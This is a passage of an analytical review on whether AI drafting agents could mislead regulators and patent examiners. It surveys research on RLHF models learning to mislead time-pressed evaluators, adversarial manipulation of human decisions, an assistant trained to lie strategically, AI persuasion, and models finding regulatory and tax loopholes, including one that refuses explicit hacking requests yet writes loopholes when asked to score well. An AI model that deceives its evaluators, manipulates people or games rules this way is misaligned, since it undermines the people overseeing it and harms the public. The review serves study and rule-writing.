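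Companies therefore seem to adapt to a published rule in practice, as Hardt and colleagues described in theory. The word list also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, which could be because companies were gaming it, but such signals often fade after publication because investors start trading on them. The readers in this study were investors, who don't approve or reject filings, so the results are better evidence of how filers behave than of how easily they could fool a regulator.

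People now commonly use language models to read company news, and companies may be disclosing less in response. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compares companies whose financial analysts had technical backgrounds, and so were more likely to use AI, with companies whose analysts lacked them. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the first group cut its voluntary forecasts by 19.8 percent of the average rate, relative to the second. The proposed explanation is that language models sometimes attribute information to companies that have disclosed nothing, which makes silence look less suspicious and leads investors to trust genuine forecasts less. The paper accepts that other explanations are possible, and an analyst's background is only a rough guide to whether they use AI.

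Evidence on wording is thinner. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* finds that text resembling AI output became more common in managers' prepared remarks to investors after early 2023, but not in their answers to questions. The AI-like text was more positive and less uncertain than other text. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a score for how far a report caters to machines, which ChatGPT and Gemini assigned to 80 reports from 20 large companies. The score rewards structured formatting and a consistent tone, which human readers may like too, so it doesn't show which audience the company had in mind. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), an earlier and widely noticed study of ChatGPT as a reader, is no longer usable because it was withdrawn in October 2025, when a co-author couldn't reproduce key results.

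### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Companies that avoid the word "restatement" usually stay within the law, but Boeing admitted breaking it in its dealings with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 MAX.

One part of the FAA decided whether the new airplane was airworthy. A separate part, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need, and relied on a small team of Boeing's technical pilots for all the relevant information. Boeing wanted a requirement no stricter than "Level B", which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" required a full-flight simulator, which would have made the airplane less attractive to airlines. In a 2014 email quoted in Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, one of the pilots imagined taking the blame for losing Level B and costing the company "tens of millions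 of dollars".

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleged that Mark Forkner, who led the team, learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and withheld it from the Evaluation Group. The group removed every mention of MCAS from its final report in July 2017, so airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it either. MCAS was operating shortly before two 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

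In January 2021 Boeing admitted that it had conspired, through two of its technical pilots, to defraud the Evaluation Group. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million (Fox Business, *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*). Prosecutors charged only one employee, Forkner, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four wire fraud counts that reached it. His lawyers had called him a scapegoat (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). One juror described the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication" (Flying magazine). In November 2025 a judge dropped the case against Boeing at the government's request, despite disagreeing with it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, a Spanish blog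 post).

Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal are compatible. Boeing accepted the facts in a deal that also barred it from contradicting them in public, while the jury heard both sides and had to decide whether one man intended to deceive. The review had a weakness regardless of either outcome, because the Evaluation Group relied on the filer to tell it what had changed and decided on training separately from the colleagues who assessed the airplane itself. Without any skill with words, a filer can exploit that kind of blind spot by leaving something out.

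### What has limited human filers

Cost has probably restrained filers more than anything else, because lawyers charge for the time it takes to draft an application for three possible art units or write another continuation. AI drafting removes much of that cost, though official fees remain. Knowledge of which examiners are lenient used to come from years of practice, but analytics companies now sell a version of it to anyone. A drafting agent could also apply that knowledge to every filing, including those of small companies that never had a specialist lawyer.

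People are also bad at noticing small regularities. No lawyer would learn from experience that a certain phrase raises the chance of approval by one percentage point, because seeing the difference would take thousands of cases. A model trained on past filings and decisions might detect the effect and could exploit it without anyone knowing.

The number of official attempts is harder to increase, because an applicant who waits 20 months for a first office action will wait just as long with an AI agent. But the agent can increase the number of private attempts, in which a drafter changes the claims and reruns a prediction, as Patent Bots already invites lawyers to do. How useful these attempts are depends on how accurate the prediction is.

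Reputation and legal risk seem to restrain people. Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut negative words less than other companies did. The companies in Barber and Diestre's study shopped for examiners mainly where lawsuits were rare. AI doesn't remove this restraint, because a company remains responsible for what it files even if an AI drafted it. But AI may weaken the restraint where the law requires proof that somebody meant to deceive. Prosecutors had years of Boeing's internal messages and still couldn't persuade a jury that Forkner meant to deceive. If a drafting agent had left out the change to MCAS because shorter submissions tended to succeed, prosecutors might have had no such messages.

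## Experiments on people judging AI output optimized for approval

Researchers have tested whether a model can learn to mislead the people who judge its work when nobody has asked it to. The judges were freelancers, students and online volunteers, not officials. But in the most useful experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often judges approved something wrong, which is very hard to do with real patents.

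### Training a model on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to check the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. The researchers could mark both tasks automatically because readers without a time limit had already settled the right answer to each question, and each programming problem came with tests, 34 on average. A program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

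The score used in training was easier to produce and cruder than this marking, as is usual in practice. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

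Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table's false-approval figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

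| Task and training score | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first reading set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, a relative increase of about 59 percent. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent, a relative increase of about 62 percent. The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output overall, although the models were hardly more accurate than before. In the first reading set-up, evaluators were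 wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

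RLHF had changed the wrong outputs in ways that suited how the evaluators checked them. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited nonsensical evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and it invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics. The generated programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the program written before RLHF. An agent could similarly word a patent application to survive the search that an examiner is likely to run.

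Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the cruder scores. Those models were more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the scores caused the problem. The researchers then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar probe had identified flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately built to write it. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing, so a detector designed for deliberate deception may miss misleading behaviour that arises from training on approval.

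### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up may account for much of this result. They found in the code that the reading model received only the opening of each passage during RLHF, and they estimated that in almost nine out of ten cases the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the reading model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

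The programming task had milder problems. The set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its result.

They did correct one of the two reading set-ups, the one based on general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from about 50 percent to more than 70 percent, whereas the original model had not improved. They found no sign of reward hacking, because accuracy rose along with the training score.

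The cause is less clear than this suggests. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of model or the instructions must also have mattered. They also had no human evaluators, so their experiment couldn't detect whether a model that is right more often is also more convincing on the questions it gets wrong.

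The original researchers replied that they had intended the flaws in the reward models, because real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes either. They said they had never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so, and that many developers also have to shorten texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't mention these limitations and presented the training as standard.

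Chandna and colleagues agree with Wen and colleagues that optimizing for human approval rewards misleading people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback. They dispute how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes models to mislead people. Given their rerun, the 24-point increase is not a reliable estimate of that effect. The human evaluators still behaved as Wen and colleagues reported, so the original study does show that people with little time can become worse at judging a model that has been trained to persuade and can't find the right answer.

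A developer of legal drafting software could easily recreate those conditions by accident. A simulated examiner that predicts grants from an application's text, without searching the prior art, is like a reward model that wasn't given the passage. It can learn which applications sound patentable but not which inventions are new. The theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened describes the same situation. The developer could add search results, and the corrected experiment suggests that a model may give correct answers when doing so raises its score. But a drafting agent can't always improve the case itself. If the client insists on claiming the whole infusion-pump valve rather than just its new spring, the agent can only optimize the presentation.

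### Practising on a model of the person

An AI system can also learn about people from their past decisions, without asking them to score its work. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this with simple games. They recorded people playing a game normally and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to manipulate that network, which stood in for a person. Finally, the adversary played against real people. A drafting agent that practised on a simulated adjudicator before filing would use the same method.

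In one game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it got people used to choosing the target, then assigned rewards to the other square when they were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50 percent. All the feedback they received was true, but the adversary had arranged which rewards they would discover, much as a drafter can steer an examiner's search with true sentences.

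In another game, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how the person was playing. Average errors still rose from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 turns. The effect is small, but the set-up is more like a filing, because a drafter must finish the text before the adjudicator reacts to it.

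In the third game, people decided in each of ten rounds how much money to entrust to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first to win trust, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalize the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them. The same method can therefore be used to steer people towards different goals.

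The adversary's success depended heavily on which learner it had trained against. In the game with two squares, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached 73 percent against that algorithm but only 58 percent against the network that imitated people. The adversary trained on people reached 55 percent against the algorithm. A simulated examiner might therefore have to reproduce a real examiner's mistakes, not just predict most decisions correctly, before a drafting agent could learn much about exploiting them. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that the predictions may fail in unusual situations, which an adversary tends to create.

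These were games for small sums, and in two of them the adversary could adjust to each person's choices during play. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but described its implications as potentially staggering.

In the 2024 study *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin applied a similar method to decisions more like an official's. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend, and judged whether a text was politically biased or toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and showed how much each fact or word had supposedly contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a model on the responses of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted people's decisions with 65 to 79 percent accuracy. They then searched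 for the explanation most likely to produce the decision they wanted, without changing the recommendation.

For their hostile test, Li and Yin chose explanations that would push people towards unfair decisions, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Compared with people who saw explanations from two standard methods, these participants made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, though in each case on only one of two measures of fairness. Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones. This suggests they didn't notice the manipulation, but nobody had warned them to look for it. When the researchers used the same method to help people decide when to trust the AI system, accuracy improved in three tasks.

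The manipulated explanations did not describe how the AI system reached its recommendation, so they were closer to lies than to clever wording. But the experiment shows that a rough model of human decisions, built with data from fewer than a hundred people, can be good enough to influence others. Patent offices and courts have published far more decisions than that, but those records rarely show how the adjudicator would have decided if the filing had been worded differently. Li and Yin could learn this by varying the explanations.

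In a later and more complicated experiment, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. After each question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant answered honestly for ten rounds, with 75 percent accuracy, and then spent 15 rounds trying to lower the team's score. It decided when to lie using a model of how the players' trust changed. When it lied, it endorsed a wrong answer from the team's most accurate player.

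Scores fell significantly when the assistant used a model of trust learned from data. A simpler model based on psychological theory produced a smaller fall that could have been chance. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done much of the damage. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because the attacker needs quick, exact feedback on who was right. The lack of such feedback limits an attacker who wants to learn from patent decisions, but it also gives examiners less chance to become suspicious. The students saw the correct answer after every round, whereas an examiner may never learn that a grant was a mistake.

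An AI system may not need a detailed model of the person it is trying to influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 233 people in which manipulative AI agents could shift people's financial and emotional decisions. Agents given only a manipulative goal could be as effective as those that also used established psychological strategies. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tests how the framing of a misleading explanation affects people's trust in a wrong answer. However, it relies on self-reported trust, and an adjudicator may trust a document and still refuse the application.

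### What expert preference can show

None of these participants were legal experts. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports the best blind test with people who were. Sixteen professors who taught contract law from the same casebook wrote questions like those students ask after class, and each answered some of the others' questions. Two Google AI systems also answered the questions. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose which of two answers they would rather give a student, and they preferred the AI answers to their colleagues' about 75 percent of the time. They flagged about 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers.

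The AI answers may have been better. Salinas and colleagues told the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and not to do any research, so the AI answers weren't being compared with the professors' best work. Longer answers tended to win, even though the researchers had told the AI systems to keep to a typical human length, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI systems' advantage. Professors whose own answers were highly rated were no less likely than the others to prefer the AI answers, which could mean that the AI answers were good or that their faults were hard to see.

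Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports similar results for patent drafting. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted patents to human ones. Both companies develop AI, and a conference remark is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Attorneys may also prefer a draft for reasons other than the patent's validity, such as how broadly it protects the client.

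To find out whether an AI draft exploited an examiner, researchers would need filings whose merits they already knew, because preferring the AI draft is not in itself an error. Suppose they identified 100 sound and 100 unsound patent applications through searches much longer than an examiner has time for. Examiners who see ordinary drafts approve 90 of the sound applications and 20 of the unsound ones. Other examiners with similar records see AI drafts with the same claims. If they approve 95 sound applications and only 10 unsound ones, the AI drafts have made the merits easier to see. If they approve 95 sound and 40 unsound, the AI drafts are leading examiners to approve more unsound applications.

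The researchers could trace the extra false grants to training by comparing drafts from the same model before and after it learned from approvals, as Wen and colleagues did with reading and programming tasks. They could then test whether a particular blind spot was responsible by removing it, for example by giving some examiners more time, and seeing whether the extra false grants disappeared. No patent office or research group seems to have published such an experiment.

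### Persuasion by volume

Experiments on persuasion compare AI systems with much stronger human competitors, though on questions of opinion with no right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed a policy issue by text message with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. They rated their agreement with the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

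The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. They sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

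Lawyers don't draft filings under the short time limits of a debate, so they don't face the debaters' main handicap. Many courts also limit the length of briefs, which further restricts the AI system's advantage. Volume could matter more where there is no strict limit and the adjudicator has to check each item separately. Patent examiners already barely read some of the longest lists of prior art, and an AI agent could cheaply produce long arguments about every document.

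Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is reassuring about elections, but an adjudicator needs to be persuaded only until the decision, and a patent can then last for nearly two decades. The AI system also got people to act immediately, although the act was far easier than signing an official decision. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

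### From volunteers to adjudicators

Adjudicators have more training than most of the people in these experiments, but it may protect them less than one would hope, since irrelevant numbers influenced even judges. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so their results don't show how much expertise helps. A patent examiner who knows infusion pumps well would probably spot an invented statistic about them, but might still not think to look at dairy equipment.

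Time is a bigger difference. Participants had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, while patent examiners have hours for each application. The experimental conditions are closer to the hurried parts of an examiner's job, such as reading a long list of documents or checking a completely rewritten set of claims late in the process. An effect that appears after three minutes might disappear after three hours, and we can't estimate from the experiments how quickly it would shrink.

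Requiring adjudicators to give reasons should also help, since they may notice that an argument is weak when they try to restate it. But US patent examiners must grant a patent unless they can state a ground for refusing it, so this requirement protects applicants from mistaken refusals better than it protects the public from mistaken grants.

Adding an opponent would probably have affected the results of these experiments more than any other change. An opponent with the full passage could have pointed out the evidence the reading model invented, and a rival persuader could have challenged the AI system's false claims. Patent examiners usually don't have this help, but judges deciding contested motions do, so the experiments probably overstate how easily an AI-drafted brief would mislead those judges.

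## Experiments in which models search rules for loopholes

A filing can defeat the purpose of a rule even when the adjudicator makes no mistake. If the filing exploits a gap in the rule, even an official who knew every fact and had unlimited time would have to approve it, because it meets the legal standard as written. The same official would refuse a filing that relies on an adjudicator's blind spot.

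The infusion-pump valve application relies on a blind spot, since an examiner who found the dairy valve would reject the broad claim. An applicant who uses a continuation to claim a competitor's new product relies on the rule itself, because even an examiner who missed nothing would have to allow a claim that met the legal requirements.

Closing a gap in the rules usually takes an amendment, while addressing an examiner's blind spot may require more review time, a wider search or an opposing party. Evidence that AI systems can find gaps therefore doesn't show that they can mislead examiners, and most experiments so far concern gaps.

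### How SocioHack works

The largest experiment is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings, and used RL to train a language model to do well in them. The 32 Historical settings start from real rules on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets. People had found loopholes in these rules, which the authorities later closed or tried to close. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. The 20 Synthetic settings contain loopholes that the researchers planted in made-up regulations, and the 20 Fictional settings move those same loopholes to invented worlds such as a magical academy.

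The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points. In the airline setting, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. The model's task is to score well, and its instructions don't tell it to look for loopholes.

In each round the first model writes six strategies. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each strategy into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from a written description of the setting, and adds up the points. The first model has no access to the list or the description. A strategy earns no reward if it breaks an existing patch, which is a clause added in an earlier round to forbid a loophole. The others earn between 0.5 and 2, depending on how they rank among the six and whether they beat the best score so far. The system then turns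 each successful loophole into a new patch and adds it to the rules for the next round. Ten rounds produce 60 strategies per setting.

### What the training added

Liu and colleagues compared RL with three ways of getting 60 strategies from the same model without training it: sampling all 60 at once, prompting the model in rounds while adding patches, and running an evolutionary search that combined and altered the best strategies. In the table, recall is the share of the answer key that at least one strategy matched. Precision is the share of strategies that matched something in the key.

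| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting in rounds | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, RL found the most loopholes and produced the fewest strategies that matched nothing. The percentages fit ten amendments per setting, which would mean 196 of 320 for RL and 172 for sampling. Sampling used an untrained model that simply tried to score well, and it still found more than half of the loopholes, so a company could get loopholes from a drafting agent by asking for good outcomes.

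Liu and colleagues repeated the training on four other open-weight models, which recovered between 46 and 52 percent of the historical amendments. The behaviour therefore isn't peculiar to one model, but the paper gives no sampling results for those four, so it's unclear whether training caused it.

Strategies that combine many tactics also score higher on recall. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of that setting's ten amendments because it covered routes, booking dates, baggage and loyalty accounts in a single paragraph.

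### Did the model remember the loopholes?

The historical loopholes had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model's training data may have included them. In the drug-patent setting, the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which the authorities had dealt with them in 2003 and 2013, then found ones that Congress has only considered closing. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the search can anticipate reform. But a model trained on text about the history of drug patents might do the same, since the unfinished reforms were also debated publicly.

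The Synthetic and Fictional settings are a better test because their rules, such as those of a magical academy, can't have been in the model's training data. With RL, models still found about 52 percent of the answer key in both settings, which is good evidence that they can find gaps in unfamiliar rules. But the planted loopholes follow ten well-known types, such as gaming a threshold or exploiting a vague definition, and human annotators made sure that a solver could discover them.

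RL's advantage mostly disappeared in these settings. Evolutionary search did about as well on the Synthetic rules, and plain sampling beat RL by 8.5 percentage points on the Fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted setting concentrates on a single weakness, which leaves little else to find, whereas real rules have many interacting gaps. Training on real rules may also have helped partly by bringing out what the model already knew about them.

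A model trained only on the Historical settings later beat models trained directly on the planted ones by more than 15 points. This favours their explanation, because it suggests that the model had learned something general about searching rules. But the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it somewhat overstates the model's advantage.

A filer would gain most from loopholes that nobody has closed yet, but the evidence that models can find them is thin. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8 percent of RL's strategies on the real rules matched no known amendment. The researchers call these "novel true positives", but they count unmatched strategies as errors when they calculate precision. A language model rated the strategies' feasibility, and no lawyer confirmed that the unmatched ones would have worked.

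### Can the simulator and the judge be trusted?

Gemini 3 Flash scored the strategies, wrote the patches and identified which strategies matched the answer key, so an error about the law could have affected all three steps. Liu and colleagues had people check two of these steps.

To check Gemini's matching of strategies to amendments, two annotators independently examined 100 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the final human verdict on 93 pairs. The first two annotators had agreed with each other on only 83, so some of these matches are a matter of opinion. In three of its seven errors, Gemini counted a strategy as a match even though it did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

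For the simulator, annotators judged whether Gemini had translated 64 strategies into reasonable actions, and they accepted 89.8 percent of the translations. In 18 cases Gemini had recorded no action, because the strategy described honest conduct that wasn't on the list. These omissions may have tilted the scores towards loopholes.

The trained model could also have learned to produce strategies that the simulator scores highly instead of finding gaps in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the policy model 441 pairs of strategies and asked which one the simulator had scored higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than guessing, and mostly favoured whichever strategy came first. This is reassuring, but training can reinforce a habit that raises the score even if the model can't predict the score when asked.

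None of these checks tests whether a strategy was legal. Nobody in SocioHack examines the strategy, asks for documents or refuses it because it defeats the purpose of the rule. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can find gaps in rules, but not whether it could get an official to approve its strategy.

### Safeguards and endless patches

When Liu and colleagues told the model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked it to score well, it almost never refused, but its answers contained loopholes. Refusals also depended on vocabulary. The model refused direct requests about realistic institutions far more often than those about the matching fictional ones. When asked to review loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative.

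When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many. In three high-stakes settings, they also tried changing the training, for example by keeping the model close to its original version. The most effective change was making the model's answers less varied, which lowered average recall from 70 to 57 percent. They didn't test outside safeguards such as expert review or monitoring after deployment.

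To test whether patching would eventually end the search, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the Historical settings. The model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 per setting. Many patches banned the tactic the model had used but didn't fix the underlying weakness, so later strategies followed the new wording but worked in much the same way. In the school example from *Strategic Classification*, a similar patch would ban parents from buying books, and parents would borrow books instead.

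The patches had some effect. In most settings the best scores came early, so later loopholes were usually worth less. In the last round, no strategy passed in four of the five settings, and only about one in six passed in the fifth. The sample is small, but it suggests the accumulated clauses were blocking most attempts. Human legislators might also have written broader patches than Gemini did. Still, the airline rules ended up with 54 extra clauses, which honest travellers would have had to follow too.

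### Tax strategies

A similar search of tax law has a more direct payoff. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), tax experts wrote out 36 known US tax-minimization strategies in full. Most came from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) list of arrangements the agency regards as abusive. The public descriptions deliberately omit details, so each strategy took at least nine hours of expert work.

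The researchers then gave two language models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert gave full marks to any strategy that worked legally and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

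Memorization seems to explain little of this. The strategies were public, but more recent models could correctly fill in a missing step only about half the time.

One of o1-preview's successful answers appears to be new. It combined existing rules on pooled funds and offsetting investments so that one taxpayer received most of a loss while others received most of the matching gain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier version in court decisions or IRS documents, though tax advisers keep much of their work secret. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), they recalled predicting three years earlier that AI would generate strategies from the text of tax law alone. However, the researchers helped the model considerably by picking the few relevant provisions out of a vast body of law. They also asked it for a tax strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that models find loopholes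 without being asked.

Their results also give reason to doubt that language models can judge legal plans reliably. The researchers altered one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer work. Three reasoning models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken strategies potentially viable. When the models graded complete strategies, their grades agreed at best moderately with the expert's. SocioHack used a newer model for a different kind of judgment, but nobody checked whether a tax lawyer would have accepted its strategies.

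In tax practice, Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a viable strategy, which has enough legal support that the taxpayer may avoid penalties, from a correct one, which would win in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope that nobody will audit them. Ambiguity in the law makes these strategies safer to try, and the tax authority's limited attention lets them succeed.

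### Hidden flaws and convenient readings

Finding a single hidden flaw seems much harder than finding some flaws when there are many. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), volunteer lawyers made small changes to real statutes that looked harmless but broke something important. In one case, they changed a few definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to forbid. Six AI models had to find these flaws as if reviewing a law before it took effect. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10 percent, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

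Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer per puzzle, while SocioHack gave its model 60 attempts at several loopholes and a score that showed which outcomes were rewarded, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The comparison suggests that AI systems may be better at finding a profitable gap in a rule than at guaranteeing that a rule has none. That would favour filers, because they need to find only one gap.

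In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models invented tax rules that combined "and" and "or" without commas, so each rule had two possible readings. The model had to decide how much tax to pay while keeping the bill low. The researchers then swapped the tax rates so that the other reading became cheaper. A model that always read the rule the same way would get the lower bill in only one version, but some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to switch to whichever reading was cheaper.

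In another test, models had to keep as many objects as possible but comply when someone asked for "some". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, although it could correctly identify that the person wanted more than one. Several other models gave more, and reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1 did not exploit the loopholes.

### Learning the auditor's habits

Models in two older simulations come closer to exploiting an adjudicator. *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (2018) used RL to train a simulated firm that could evade tax and faced a risk of audit. The firm evaded heavily right after an audit, when another was less likely. Evasion is illegal, so the firm had found a weakness in the audit schedule rather than a loophole in the tax code. The proposed remedy was to spread audits more evenly.

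In *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues let tax schemes and audit policies evolve in response to each other. The schemes adapted to the signs that auditors used to choose cases. The two sides kept oscillating, and neither won for good.

Both simulations include something like a blind spot, because the filer gains by predicting where the auditor will look. But their auditors are formulas and checklists that don't read anything, so the results provide little evidence about persuading a person. SocioHack and the experiments with tax strategies, planted flaws and ambiguous rules all test the ability to find or use weaknesses in a text.

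### Using the search to write better rules

Rule-makers could run the same searches before a rule takes effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed this for tax law in *Shelter Check* (Tax Notes, 2022). Congressional staff could test a bill before a vote, the IRS could test draft guidance, and a judge could test an opinion and narrow it if it would open a new tax loophole. *Shelter Check* warned that if large accounting or law firms built such a tool first, the treasury could lose a great deal of money without anyone noticing. The researchers have since shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers and published only five.

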